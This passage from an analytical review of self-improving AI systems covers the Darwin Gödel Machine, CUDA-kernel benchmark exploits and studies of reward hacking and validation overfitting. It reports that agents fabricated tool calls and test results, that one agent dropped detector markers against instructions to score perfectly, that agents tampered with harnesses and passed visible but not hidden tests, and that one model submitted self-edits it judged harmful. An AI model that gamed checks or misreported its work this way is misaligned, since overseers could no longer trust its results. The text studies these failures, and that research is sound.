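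Lenat also let Eurisko modify its own control code, hoping the program would improve it, but he reports that this always caused bugs. Eurisko therefore provides evidence about a program that rewrites its own rules of thumb, but very little about one that successfully rewrites the loop that applies them.

The digital evolution collection contains one clear case of a search that changed its own procedure. Some experiments let the mutation rate evolve. Researchers expected this to help, but mutation disappeared. Suppose nine mutations in ten are harmful. An organism that copies itself exactly passes on its full score, while most offspring of a mutating organism score lower than their parent. Selection in each generation then favours exact copying, even though the population can't improve further without mutation.

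Evolved programs can also fill up with useless code, because it makes random changes less likely to hit code that matters. Offspring are then more likely to keep their parents' scores, but the programs take longer to run and adapt more slowly.

The loss of mutation isn't a cap by the definitions used earlier, because the score stops rising as well. The score may be a good measure of how well each organism performs now, but it doesn't measure how likely its descendants are to improve. According to Lehman and colleagues, the problem goes away when selection doesn't focus on short-term gains in fitness.

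## Coding agents that rewrite themselves and game their score

Eurisko broke whenever Lenat let it modify its own control code. Language models can now usually edit a working program without breaking it, so an agent can rewrite most of its own code and test the result. The best-documented example is the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues ran it on two coding benchmarks and then on a different objective, which one of its agents gamed.

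### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The machine starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with two tools. One tool runs shell commands, and the other views a file or overwrites the whole of it. Each iteration produces one new agent:

1. The search picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance rises roughly in proportion to its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. The chance never reaches zero, so a weak agent can still become a parent.
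2. The parent analyzes the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one feature to add.
3. The parent receives this proposal as an ordinary coding task and carries it out on its own code, which creates the new agent.
4. The new agent attempts some benchmark tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

Full benchmarks are expensive to run, so testing happens in stages. On SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects, every new agent attempts 10 problems, and those that show they can still edit code attempt 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140. On Polyglot, an agent must solve over 40% of 10 tasks to reach the 50-task stage.

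The agents can change their tools, prompts and workflow, but not the language model's weights, the rules of the archive or how the search chooses parents. Zhang and colleagues assume that a better coder is also a better self-improver, since rewriting an agent is a coding task.

The archive gives some protection against lucky scores, because an overrated agent doesn't stop others from becoming parents. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. The logs are a weakness, however, because they give the parent much more information about the validation tasks than the single bit per query that Bertran and colleagues allowed their agents.

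### What 80 iterations achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on each benchmark. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench, tasks used for selection | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used for selection | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full set | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, with the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
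| SWE-bench, with the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The best Polyglot agent scored 7.3 points higher on the selection tasks than on the full set, and luck could explain the whole gap. For an agent that solves 30.7% of tasks in the long run, a score on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 points. If equally good agents had independent luck, the best of two would score about 34% on average, the best of five about 38% and the best of 80 about 47%. Most of the 80 agents were probably weaker than the winner, and they all faced the same tasks, so luck should produce a top score well below 47%.

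The staged testing may add to the inflation. An agent that solves 30.7% of tasks in the long run has only about a one-in-six chance of solving at least five of ten equally hard tasks. If those ten tasks count toward the 50, such agents that pass the first stage would average about 35% on the 50, even without further selection. Overfitting through the logs could also inflate the score, and a single run can't distinguish it from luck. The 50 tasks don't seem to have been unusually easy, since the starting agent did equally well on both sets.

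The gain shrinks from 24.0 points on the 50 selection tasks to 16.5 on the full set of 225, a drop of about 31%. But the full set includes the selection tasks. If both agents repeated their results on those, the starting agent solved 25 of the other 175 tasks and the best agent solved 50. The gain on new tasks is then about 40% smaller than on the selection tasks, though the best agent still solves twice as many new tasks as the starting agent. The 50.0% on SWE-bench also comes from selection tasks, but there were up to 200 of them, so luck should matter less.

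The transfer results are the best evidence of a real gain, because stored answers or tricks tied to one benchmark would be useless on the other. The agent evolved on SWE-bench gained 14.7 points on Polyglot, nearly as many as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. Transfer in the opposite direction is much less convincing, since the agent evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, reaching 24.5%. If both SWE-bench scores come from 200 tasks, as the 24.5% suggests, that gain is nine tasks, which chance could easily produce.

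The best SWE-bench agent also kept its advantage with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, it solved 59.5% of 200 tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. With o3-mini, the figures were 33.0% and 23.0%. Many of the changes the machine made would help with almost any coding task. Agents could now view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file. They could also make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best one.

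### The agent that removed the markers

When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside the SWE-bench agents, sometimes wrote a tool call and the tool's output as plain text without calling the tool. In one log it wrote that six tests had passed, although it had run none. Zhang and colleagues gave the machine the new objective of eliminating these fabrications.

They tested each agent on only three SWE-bench tasks because they reasoned that an agent that fabricated something in one task would probably do so in others. Their detector looked for special markers that an agent's code added to the record whenever the agent really used a tool. A model that invented a tool call tended to imitate this record, including the markers, so markers in the model's own text revealed a fabrication.

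On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for avoiding fabrications. If it fabricated nothing, it could earn up to one more point for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so a perfect agent scored 2.0.

Zhang and colleagues ran 150 iterations, and agent 96 scored 1.67 without gaming its score. Its ancestors had first improved the records of tool use to make fabrications easier to detect. Later versions removed an invented call from the output when no tool had run. This is a partial solution because the model may still invent the call, but the false report no longer reaches anyone who relies on the output.

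Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications but still had the original problem. It had stopped adding the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, and recorded tool use in another format. The detector searched only for the markers, so the agent received full marks when there were none.

The detector treated missing evidence as success, as the tests did when a GenProg variant deleted its answer files. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a similar case in a loop that improved the instructions of an AI judge of code quality. The loop replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped giving ratings. The evaluation code then gave everything a default rating of 3 out of 5. This happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop kept the change. Counting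 a missing marker or rating as a failure would have prevented both exploits.

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification because they found that agents gamed their score more often when the functions were visible, though they don't report how much more often. Hiding the functions didn't prevent gaming, because the agents still wrote the record that the functions read, so an evaluator's inputs need protection as well as its code.

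It's unclear whether the agent removed the markers to beat the detector. The edit looks like ordinary tidying of a log format, and an agent that couldn't read the detector may not have known how the edit would affect its score. The failure could therefore be causal or adversarial.

The exploit did little harm because people inspected the winning code and the archive still held agent 96. A loop that automatically returned its top-scoring agent would have returned agent 114, whose fabrications the detector could no longer flag.

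### An audit of released runs

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) estimated how often tampering happens by using a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, to audit the published records of several systems. The paper reports at least one case of tampering in 63.1% of iterations of the Darwin Gödel Machine, 73.6% of iterations of the system from *Hyperagents*, and 18.3% of iterations of AFlow, a system that searches over agent workflows.

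These figures are hard to read as rates of gaming, because Wang and colleagues define tampering broadly and their auditor makes mistakes. They count any edit that breaks a duty, such as recording results accurately or tracking which version produced them, even if the edit doesn't raise the score. On edits that the researchers had planted, the auditor caught 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. At that rate, if false alarms are independent, the auditor will flag an iteration containing ten harmless edits 48% of the time. The planted harmless edits closely resembled tampering, so ordinary edits probably cause fewer false alarms.

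The best agents at the end of the Darwin Gödel Machine runs carried an average of 3.5 audit findings from their own history, some dating from the first ten iterations. This is to be expected, because descendants inherit their parents' code and selection by score doesn't weed out a faulty record-keeping routine that leaves the score intact. The transfer results suggest that any accumulated tampering did not prevent real progress, at least on SWE-bench.

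### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

The AI CUDA Engineer, built by the Japanese company Sakana AI, improves other programs instead of itself, but it shows how much a benchmark's flaws can inflate a result. The system writes CUDA kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on Nvidia graphics chips. It translates an operation from the software library PyTorch into a kernel and asks language models for variants. It then checks each variant's output against PyTorch's and scores the correct ones by speed.

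Sakana first announced kernels 10 to 100 times faster than plain PyTorch. It later apologized, acknowledging that the system could exploit the benchmark and promising a revised paper. The apology now appears at the top of the news report *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

The revised paper uses KernelBench, a public set of kernel-writing tasks whose original version had several loopholes. *Kevin* (2025) explains that the checker ran the PyTorch version just before the tested kernel, which could then receive the same memory with the correct answer still in it, so a kernel that computed only part of the answer would pass. *Kevin* closed this loophole by running the tested kernel first. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists kernels that do nothing among the common exploits.

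Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) reported the corrected results in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. Their revised system averaged a 3.13 times speedup over PyTorch on 200 KernelBench tasks, but 1.49 times without the tasks they judged to be flawed. The gain fell from 213% to 49%, a drop of more than three quarters. The two averages cover different tasks, so this drop is only roughly comparable to one measured on a single set of tasks.

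A few extreme results probably account for much of the difference. One task multiplied a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off its diagonal, by another matrix. The PyTorch version did not exploit the zeros, and a kernel that did ran 51 times faster. Another task ended by expressing a single number as a proportion of itself, which always gives 1. A kernel that wrote in the 1 directly ran 124 times faster. If 3.13 is a plain average over 200 tasks, these two kernels alone add almost 0.9 to it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems concern rare but very large errors like these.

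Lange and colleagues call both kernels cheating, although both shortcuts are mathematically valid, unlike reusing an old answer from memory. Someone who needed to multiply by a diagonal matrix would want the faster kernel. The fault lay in the tasks, where a large speedup was little evidence of skill at writing kernels.

To replace KernelBench, Lange and colleagues built a harder benchmark that checks kernels under several starting conditions and input sizes. The system still achieved speedups of up to 2.5 times on this benchmark for forward computations, the kind a neural network performs when in use. Some kernels had adapted to the input sizes used in the search. Kernels for two simple operations lost performance on other sizes, while those for a more complex part of an image-recognition network kept their advantage. *CompoundingKernel* (2026), a later paper on kernel-writing agents, lists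 systems with similar defences, such as giving no reward to kernels that fall back on PyTorch.

### Whether longer searches game more

Two larger experiments measured how often code-improving agents raise a visible score without a matching gain on hidden tests. In both, the agents improved other programs, not their own code.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analysed thousands of runs with three language models and five agent designs. The share of optimizations that improved the visible score without improving performance on hidden tasks was 73.8% on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems. As the search went from 10 steps to 100, the rate rose from 26.4% to 57.8%. Asking agents to criticize their own work lowered the KernelBench rate by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but it didn't help consistently on ALE-Bench and sometimes made gaming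 more common.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a simple data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, while the hidden tests combined the same features. In the database task, visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, and a hidden test required both in a single query. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. The coding agent Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones under all three search methods. Stronger models had smaller gaps. Longer searches did not reliably close the gaps and sometimes widened them.

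Both papers call these failures reward hacking, but their measures also count failures where the agent wasn't gaming the tests. An agent that makes each feature work but fails to connect them will show the same gap as one that recognizes the tests. Some exploits did look deliberate, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized its test inputs. But Zhao and colleagues found that the gap tended to grow with the size of the program, as one would expect if many agents struggled to make the parts work together.

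The loop in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) produced agents that gamed held-out kernel tasks less often than their ancestors did, so more selection does not necessarily lead to more gaming.

### A model that broke its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let models edit their weights (the numbers inside their neural networks), which the Darwin Gödel Machine leaves unchanged. They gave each of four sizes of Qwen3.5 its graded answers to practice maths problems and let it read and overwrite its weights with Python code. Each model could run itself up to 20 times to test its edits, but could not use any ordinary training method. All four started with the same obvious fault: many of their answers ran out of space before they finished.

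The model with 9 billion parameters mostly added random noise to its last layers. It solved 47.5% of 200 held-out problems before the edit and none afterwards. Every answer became garbled text that ran to the length limit.

The model had no rising score to mislead it, so this was not metric gaming. It tested its edits on a few problems that it already failed, so the tests could hardly show a loss of accuracy, which was the likely damage. There was still some warning, because in one test every answer from the edited model got stuck in a loop. The model concluded that its changes had "made things worse or had no effect" but submitted them anyway. Its instructions were to submit nothing unless an edit helped, but it was not forced to act on the test results.

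The 4-billion-parameter model tested its edits on problems it could often solve. In all 17 tests, the unedited version solved 40 to 50% of the problems and the edited version solved none. The model kept adding edits, but withdrew them all at the end.

The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, did improve itself. In eight sessions, the researchers' software checked each proposed edit once on reserved practice problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew in five sessions and submitted an edit in the other three, the best of which raised accuracy by 6.6 points on 490 held-out problems. Fan and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the check. In two earlier sessions without it, the model gained 1.1 points once and withdrew its edit the other time, so the larger model already used its own tests more sensibly.

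The improved model also hit the length limit less often, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. Some of the 6.6-point gain may therefore come from finishing more answers rather than from better mathematics.

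## Whether a better score makes a better self-improver

The transfer results suggest that the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent really was a better coder. But a loop that edits itself also relies on such an agent to write the next version. For progress to speed up, agents with higher scores must be better at producing further improvements, and they may not be, even when the score measures task performance perfectly. The digital organisms that stopped mutating were an extreme case. They scored well, but their descendants could no longer improve.

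If only this link fails, the loop can still make progress, as any search can when a fixed procedure proposes the changes, but it doesn't get better at improving itself.

### Self-modification as a coding task

Zhang and colleagues assume that a coding agent with a better benchmark score is also better at improving itself, because both tasks involve changing a codebase to meet a written request. SICA, the system in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), depends on this assumption even more, because the best agent so far always writes the next version. SICA chooses the best agent by a weighted total of benchmark score (half), cost (a quarter) and running time (a quarter).

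The argument covers only part of self-modification. A benchmark task states the problem to solve, but before an agent can edit itself, something has to work out from the logs which change would help most. *Hyperagents* points out that the Darwin Gödel Machine does this with a fixed procedure that its researchers wrote. This makes self-modification more like a benchmark task than it would be if the agents also had to design the procedure.

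Zhang and colleagues compared the full machine with a version in which the starting agent wrote every modification. That version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off, and the full machine did better on both benchmarks. This suggests that the evolved agents were better than the starting agent at making modifications. It is much weaker evidence that the higher-scoring of two evolved agents is better at making them, though the machine uses the score to judge this when it picks parents.

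Even the first conclusion is uncertain, as Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) explain in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. They call whatever proposes the changes the *improver*. Once two runs diverge, their improvers work on different agents, and some agents are easier to improve than others. In one of their examples, agents A and B both score zero, but any improver would raise A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If an early improver works on A and a later one on B, the later one looks far better, although the two are equally skilled. More runs of the same kind would not solve this, but a *swap test* does, because it gives both improvers identical copies of one agent and the same budget.

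Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed to have produced a better improver, only four ran a swap test with matched budgets. The later improver did better in three of these tests, and the fourth, on STOP, gave mixed results. In one of the three, on MetaRSI, the original improver raised performance by 4.9 points and the updated one by 7.2. Improvers can therefore get better, but most of the studies that claimed this relied on weaker comparisons.

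### Scoring an agent by its descendants

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) checked the link in the finished search trees of three systems. For each agent, they compared the measure the system used to choose parents with the best score among the agent's descendants, not counting the agent itself.

| System and measure | Correlation on 60 SWE-bench tasks | Correlation on Polyglot |
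| --- | --- | --- |
| SICA, agent's own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, agent's own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, pooled score | 0.78 | 0.63 |

These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weights, the three SWE-bench figures are much closer together, at 0.44, 0.41 and 0.51.

Some of the mismatch is probably noise. If an agent solves half of all tasks in the long run, its score on a 60-task test has a standard error of about 6.5 points. If the agents' real abilities had a standard deviation of 5 points, noise in their own scores would reduce a true correlation of 0.6 to about 0.37. The low correlations therefore don't prove that coding and self-improvement are very different skills.

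The pooled score in the last row is the Huxley-Gödel Machine's alternative. It covers an agent's *clade*, meaning the agent and all its descendants:

pooled score = tasks the clade has passed / tasks the clade has attempted

Here is an invented tree in which agents A and B have two children each, and every agent has attempted 20 tasks:

| Agent | Own score | Pooled score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 14/20 = 70% | 30/60 = 50% |
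| A's first child | 9/20 = 45% | 45% |
| A's second child | 7/20 = 35% | 35% |
| B | 11/20 = 55% | 36/60 = 60% |
| B's first child | 13/20 = 65% | 65% |
| B's second child | 12/20 = 60% | 60% |

A search that selects parents by their own scores would modify A again, although both earlier modifications made it much worse. B, whose children both improved on it, has a higher pooled score than A, and B's first child has the highest of all. A may code well but modify itself badly, or it may have been lucky on its 20 tasks, and in either case it is a poor choice of parent.

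For each agent, the real system draws a random success rate from the range that the clade's results make plausible. It then modifies the agent with the highest draw, which isn't always the top agent. An agent with few results has a wide range, so it still gets chosen sometimes. The system also gives more tests to agents that do well, so the best members of a clade count for more in the pooled score.

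The pooled score is meant to estimate how good the best agent in the clade will be when the search ends. Wang, Piękos and colleagues prove that anyone who knew this quantity exactly could implement a Gödel machine, under assumptions that include that only the final agent matters, tests are repeatable and proofs use no resources. The pooled score is a rough estimate because it averages past results to predict a future maximum.

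With 800 task attempts per system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's final agent solved 34 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 32. Luck could easily explain a gap of two tasks. The difference in computing time was much larger, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine using 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine using 1,231. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine also ran its edits and tests in parallel and could stop testing weak agents early, so the difference can't all be due to the pooled score.

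Pooling doesn't correct a mismatch between score and true performance. If A had stored some benchmark answers and passed them on, the whole clade would score higher. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison from *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) in which an agent evolved on Polyglot with the Huxley-Gödel method lost 3.4 points on a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, tested how well existing score-based selection rules choose parents. They took four groups of four evolved agents, made three variants of each agent, and identified the parent in each group whose variants gained the most on average. On banking tasks, the rules would have picked that parent 17.5% of the time with one harness and 8.8% with another, below the 25% expected from choosing at random. On coding tasks, the figures were 59.5% and 55.7%.

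The same procedure wrote all the variants, so the experiment measured how easy the agents were to improve, not how good they were at improving themselves. This limits its apparent support for the view that the link holds for coding. The experiment also identified only four best parents. The highest-scoring agent was never one of them, but that would happen by chance 32% of the time (0.75⁴). The measure also subtracts the parent's own score, which puts high scorers at a disadvantage.

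### Making the modification procedure editable

*Hyperagents* gives an example where the coding argument fails: an agent that gets better at writing poetry won't necessarily get better at editing its own code. Its system therefore lets the meta agent, which chooses and writes the changes, also rewrite itself. On Polyglot, this system improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. On two other tasks, predicting whether conferences accept papers and designing rewards for training robots, it clearly beat the original Darwin Gödel Machine, whose fixed instructions were meant for coding. When researchers rewrote those instructions by hand for each task, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. An editable procedure may therefore mainly save people the work of customizing a fixed one.

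The paper also measures an improver's skill directly. The researchers held a meta agent fixed, let it work for 50 iterations, and recorded how much the best resulting task agent outperformed the initial one on test data. They took agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and gave them a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They chose these agents by how much their descendants had improved, not by the agents' own scores.

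| Meta agent | Starting task agent | Median gain in accuracy, five runs (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial | Initial | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.13) |
| Initial | Evolved | 0.10 (0.00 to 0.56) |
| Evolved | Initial | 0.62 (0.55 to 0.66) |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.63 (0.54 to 0.63) |

The first and third rows amount to a swap test, and their results differ greatly. The evolved meta agents had added code to track which changes helped and a memory for diagnoses and plans to use in later rounds.

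The comparison uses a weak baseline, though. The initial task agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and the initial meta agent usually failed to fix even that. The same formatting problem had occurred in paper review, so the evolved meta agents may already have been adapted to handle it. Their advantage also seems to shrink over time. When the meta agents could keep changing and the runs lasted 200 iterations, those that started from evolved agents reached 0.640 and those from the initial agent reached 0.610, which is not a significant difference.

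The design in *Hyperagents* only partly removes the need for task skill and self-modification skill to go together, though the paper presents that need as removed. In the main experiments, a fixed rule like the Darwin Gödel Machine's still favoured parents with high task scores, so a variant with an excellent meta agent but a poor task score would get few chances to produce new variants.

### The ignition test

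In AIDE², the system described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, one research agent proposes rewrites of another (the outer loop), and the rewritten agent attempts research tasks (the inner loop). In the main run, the outer-loop agent was a product that people had developed over two years. The researchers argue that progress can accelerate only if an evolved agent drives the outer loop better than the agent that produced it, a comparison they call the *ignition test*.

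The experiment had two arms, both of which began with AIDE47, the best agent from the first 50 steps of the main run, as the agent to rewrite. AIDE47 proposed the rewrites in one arm, and the human-built agent proposed them in the other. Each arm consisted of three independent runs of 50 steps.

| Outer-loop agent | Mean final grade | Steps for the mean to reach its final level |
| --- | --- | --- |
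| AIDE47 | 0.780 | about 20 |
| Human-built agent | 0.782 | about 40 |

The researchers call the result inconclusive. With three runs per arm and final grades that varied from run to run, they don't claim that either agent is the better improver or that AIDE47 is faster, only that AIDE47 showed no obvious loss of ability as an improver.

AIDE47 was better than the human-built agent at research tasks, outscoring it on three of four held-out benchmarks and roughly matching it on the fourth, but it was not detectably better at improving a research agent. However, the final grades may have been a poor way to detect a difference. The main run also ended at 0.778, after 100 steps. If these tasks leave little room for improvement above 0.78, even a much better improver would finish near that score, and speed would be more informative. Reaching the same level in half the steps would be an important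 advantage if it held up in more runs.

### Why this link costs more to test

Researchers can check whether a higher score reflects better task performance by running two finished agents on new tasks. With 200 tasks each, that takes 400 attempts. To find out which agent is the better improver, they have to let each one run its own self-improvement loop. With three runs per agent, 50 variants per run and 60 tasks per variant, that takes 18,000 attempts, 45 times as many, not counting tests of the final agents on new tasks.

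The results are also noisier. Two runs with the same improver can take different paths, and the score of every variant is uncertain. If a loop accepts a bad variant because it got a lucky score, the rest of the run builds on it.

Suppose that final grades have a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs, and that one improver is really better by 0.005. By a common rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about 16 × (0.01/0.005)² = 64 runs of each improver. AIDE²'s main run produced 100 versions in eight days. At that pace, 128 runs of 50 steps each would take 512 days of running time. The AIDE² paper describes the cost of a decisive test as prohibitive, and a loop can't run one every time it chooses a parent.

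Measuring every descendant instead of only the best one gets more data from each run. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) averages the scores on the same ten tasks of all the agents that a run produces over 40 generations, so each run gives 40 measurements instead of one. In the median run, the average was 17.0% for the system from *Hyperagents* and 29.5% when a model that had learned to predict the effects of changes guided the edits. But a high average can also come from cautious edits that rarely break anything and rarely lead to better agents.

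## Validation gains that vanish on new data in automated research

Finding out which of two agents is the better improver can take thousands of extra test runs, but checking whether a loop's gains hold on new data takes much less testing. Several groups have now checked this for research agents by scoring every candidate on both validation and held-out data and showing the loop only the validation score. In some searches the whole gain disappeared on new data, and in others most of it survived.

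### A search that fitted six models

The clearest gap comes from a side experiment in *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on benchmarks for agents that operate a computer by screen, mouse and keyboard. These benchmarks are expensive to run, so the researchers wanted a small set of tasks that would predict a model's score on the full set. They asked a coding agent to invent methods for choosing 32 of 107 tasks and predicting the full score from them.

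The coding agent had the results of six models. To score a method, the researchers fitted it to five of the models, measured its prediction error on the sixth, and repeated this for each model in turn. The agent received the average error, called the validation error, and could revise its method. The researchers also tested every method on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw. Over 34 methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

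The validation error covered only twelve numbers, a partial-credit score and a completion rate for each of six models. The agent could change both the tasks and the prediction formula, which gave it many ways to fit those numbers. Trying 34 unrelated methods would be unlikely to bring the error so close to zero by luck, so the agent probably used the feedback to fit these six models specifically. The description-length argument does little to rule out overfitting here, because the agent had the models' results as well as the scores.

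One held-out model is weak evidence about small changes. Elsewhere in the paper, the error for partial credit, averaged over nine models, was 4.36 points with 49 tasks, 2.16 with 50 and 4.21 with 51. Measurements this unstable could easily hide a real improvement of a point. But a method with a true error near 0.01 would be very unlikely to be off by four points on a new model. The two curves have the shape of a cap, though 34 methods are too few to confirm one.

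### Good solutions lost at the final choice

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, found a smaller gap between validation and test results on 22 tasks from MLE-bench. This benchmark uses past Kaggle competitions and awards an agent a medal if its solution would have placed high enough among the human entrants. The agents scored themselves by *cross-validation*, training on most of the data, testing on the rest and rotating the parts. The medal rate of one agent, AIDE, which always works on its best solution so far, kept rising for 24 hours when judged by its own validation scores, but levelled off and then fell slightly on the held-out test.

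To find out where the loss occurred, Toledo and colleagues gave the search access to the test scores. Using these scores throughout the search raised medal rates by 9.4 to 16.6 points, depending on the search method. Using them only to pick the final submission raised medal rates by 9 to 13 points, and recovered the entire loss for the two methods that explored more widely. The searches had therefore produced better solutions than the ones they submitted.

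*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes a single run with the same problem. An agent found a competitive forecasting model within five minutes and kept improving it, but its final choice did much worse on new data than both of its earlier attempts.

The 9 to 13 points probably overstate what a better selection rule could recover, because picking the highest test score also selects for luck on the test. Suppose a search ends with two equally good solutions, each with an independent 45% chance of a medal. A rule that doesn't use the test results can win a medal only 45% of the time, but picking the better test result wins one 70% of the time (1 − 0.55²). Real candidates are scored on the same test data, so their luck is not independent and the effect is smaller. The same caution applies to the paper's finding that taking the best test score among the top three candidates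 by validation score adds about 10 points.

### What hidden evaluation changed

In a follow-up, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, changed how the agents get their scores. Like AIDE², which also hides its grading from the agents, their system keeps the answers out of reach:

- The researchers split the data once, before the search, so every candidate faces the same examples. They use 80% for training, 10% for scores during the search and 10% for the final choice.
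- The agents no longer score themselves. Separate code runs each solution and returns only a number.
- The final choice depends on the last 10%, which has played no part in the search.

The evaluation ran the system three times on each of 30 Kaggle competitions. The main measure was percentile rank, which is 100 for first place on the human leaderboard and 0 for last.

| Version, all with Gemini 3.0 | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
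| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without hidden evaluation | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Hidden evaluation, but every attempt starts from scratch | 64.0 | 65.2 |

With the newer Gemini 3.1, the full system rose from 81.5 to 83.1. These averages have standard errors of three to four points, so the gains after the first day are uncertain, although comparing the same runs at two times removes some of the noise. The effect of hidden evaluation is much larger than these errors. The last row shows that building on earlier winners beat starting fresh by about 8 points after one day and 11 after three, so repeated selection on one fixed score produced real gains.

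Hambardzumyan and colleagues then looked for overfitting. If the agents had been overfitting the search data, choosing the final solution by its search score should have given worse test results as the search went on. The results kept improving, and choosing by the score on the untouched 10% made little difference. The researchers conclude that evaluation noise, not memorization, caused the decline in earlier work. They warn that overfitting may still appear as agents get more computing power.

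This is good evidence that the gains don't become losses on new data, but weaker evidence that they don't shrink, since a search can overfit somewhat and still improve. All the later candidates descend from parents that did well on the search data, so even someone using an untouched set to pick the winner can choose only among solutions that the search data has shaped. Comparing the winner's scores on the two sets would test for shrinkage more directly.

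The size of the search data may explain why these agents fared so much better than the one with six models. Suppose a competition leaves 5,000 examples for the search score, and each of 500 candidates has a true accuracy of 80%. Even if the chance errors in their scores were independent, the best score would be only about 1.7 points too high.

### Bugs that look like noise

It's unclear from the experiment which part of hidden evaluation helped, because the researchers fixed the data split and took scoring away from the agents at the same time. The first change removes lucky splits, and the second removes faulty scoring code.

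Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe a bug in an agent's code for a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The code stored the correct outcomes as text but set the scoring function to expect numbers. The function found no matches and returned an error of 0.0, a perfect result, for any predictions. A search that relied on this score would keep the solution as its best forever.

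They list such bugs alongside lucky splits as corruptions of the search signal, but the two need different remedies. Repeating the test usually removes the advantage of a lucky split, but it leaves the false score from a bug like this in place, as with the rare ten-point bug in the earlier example.

An agent's own checks may share its mistakes. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) describes an agent that applied the wrong combinatorial rule when building a simulator. The simulator scored well on the agent's internal validation, but nearly everything it produced failed the outside evaluation. The agent wasn't cheating, and more data of the same kind would not have corrected the rule.

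Agents that score their own solutions can still make progress. Toledo and colleagues' newer agents chose solutions by their own validation scores and kept improving in runs of up to five days.

### Small gaps on 18 research problems

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine learning problems in areas such as privacy, fairness and continual learning. All the agents used the same language model and code editor and had 100 steps per run. The agents saw only validation scores, and the researchers ran a single held-out test at the end.

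On a scale where 1 is the distance between the worst and best possible results, the agents' average test gains ranged from 0.13 to 0.19. The average absolute difference between validation gain and test gain ranged from 0.025 to 0.045. If all of that difference were inflation, the agents would have lost between 11% and 23% of their validation gains on new data. The true loss is probably smaller, because runs that did better on the test than on validation also add to the average, so noise alone would make it positive.

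Runs with larger test gains did not have significantly larger gaps. Autoresearch is a simple agent that keeps a change only if the validation score rises. It reached its best score later than any other agent, at step 91 on average, but its gap was in the middle of the range.

Using a larger validation set to guard against overfitting can also lower test scores when evaluations are limited. *RoboPhD* (2026) reports that test scores rose in all eight paired comparisons when two optimization methods, under a tight evaluation budget, used validation sets of 100 examples instead of 200. The smaller set let one of the methods, GEPA, try about 13 candidates instead of seven. A search with 13 candidates has little opportunity to overfit, so trying more candidates helped more than measuring each one more precisely. A loop with thousands of candidates might need the larger set.

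### False gains that pass a held-out test

AIRA2's agents still found answers elsewhere despite hidden evaluation. On AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent research, the system beat the best published result on 11. Hambardzumyan and colleagues read the code for those solutions and judged only six of the 11 clean.

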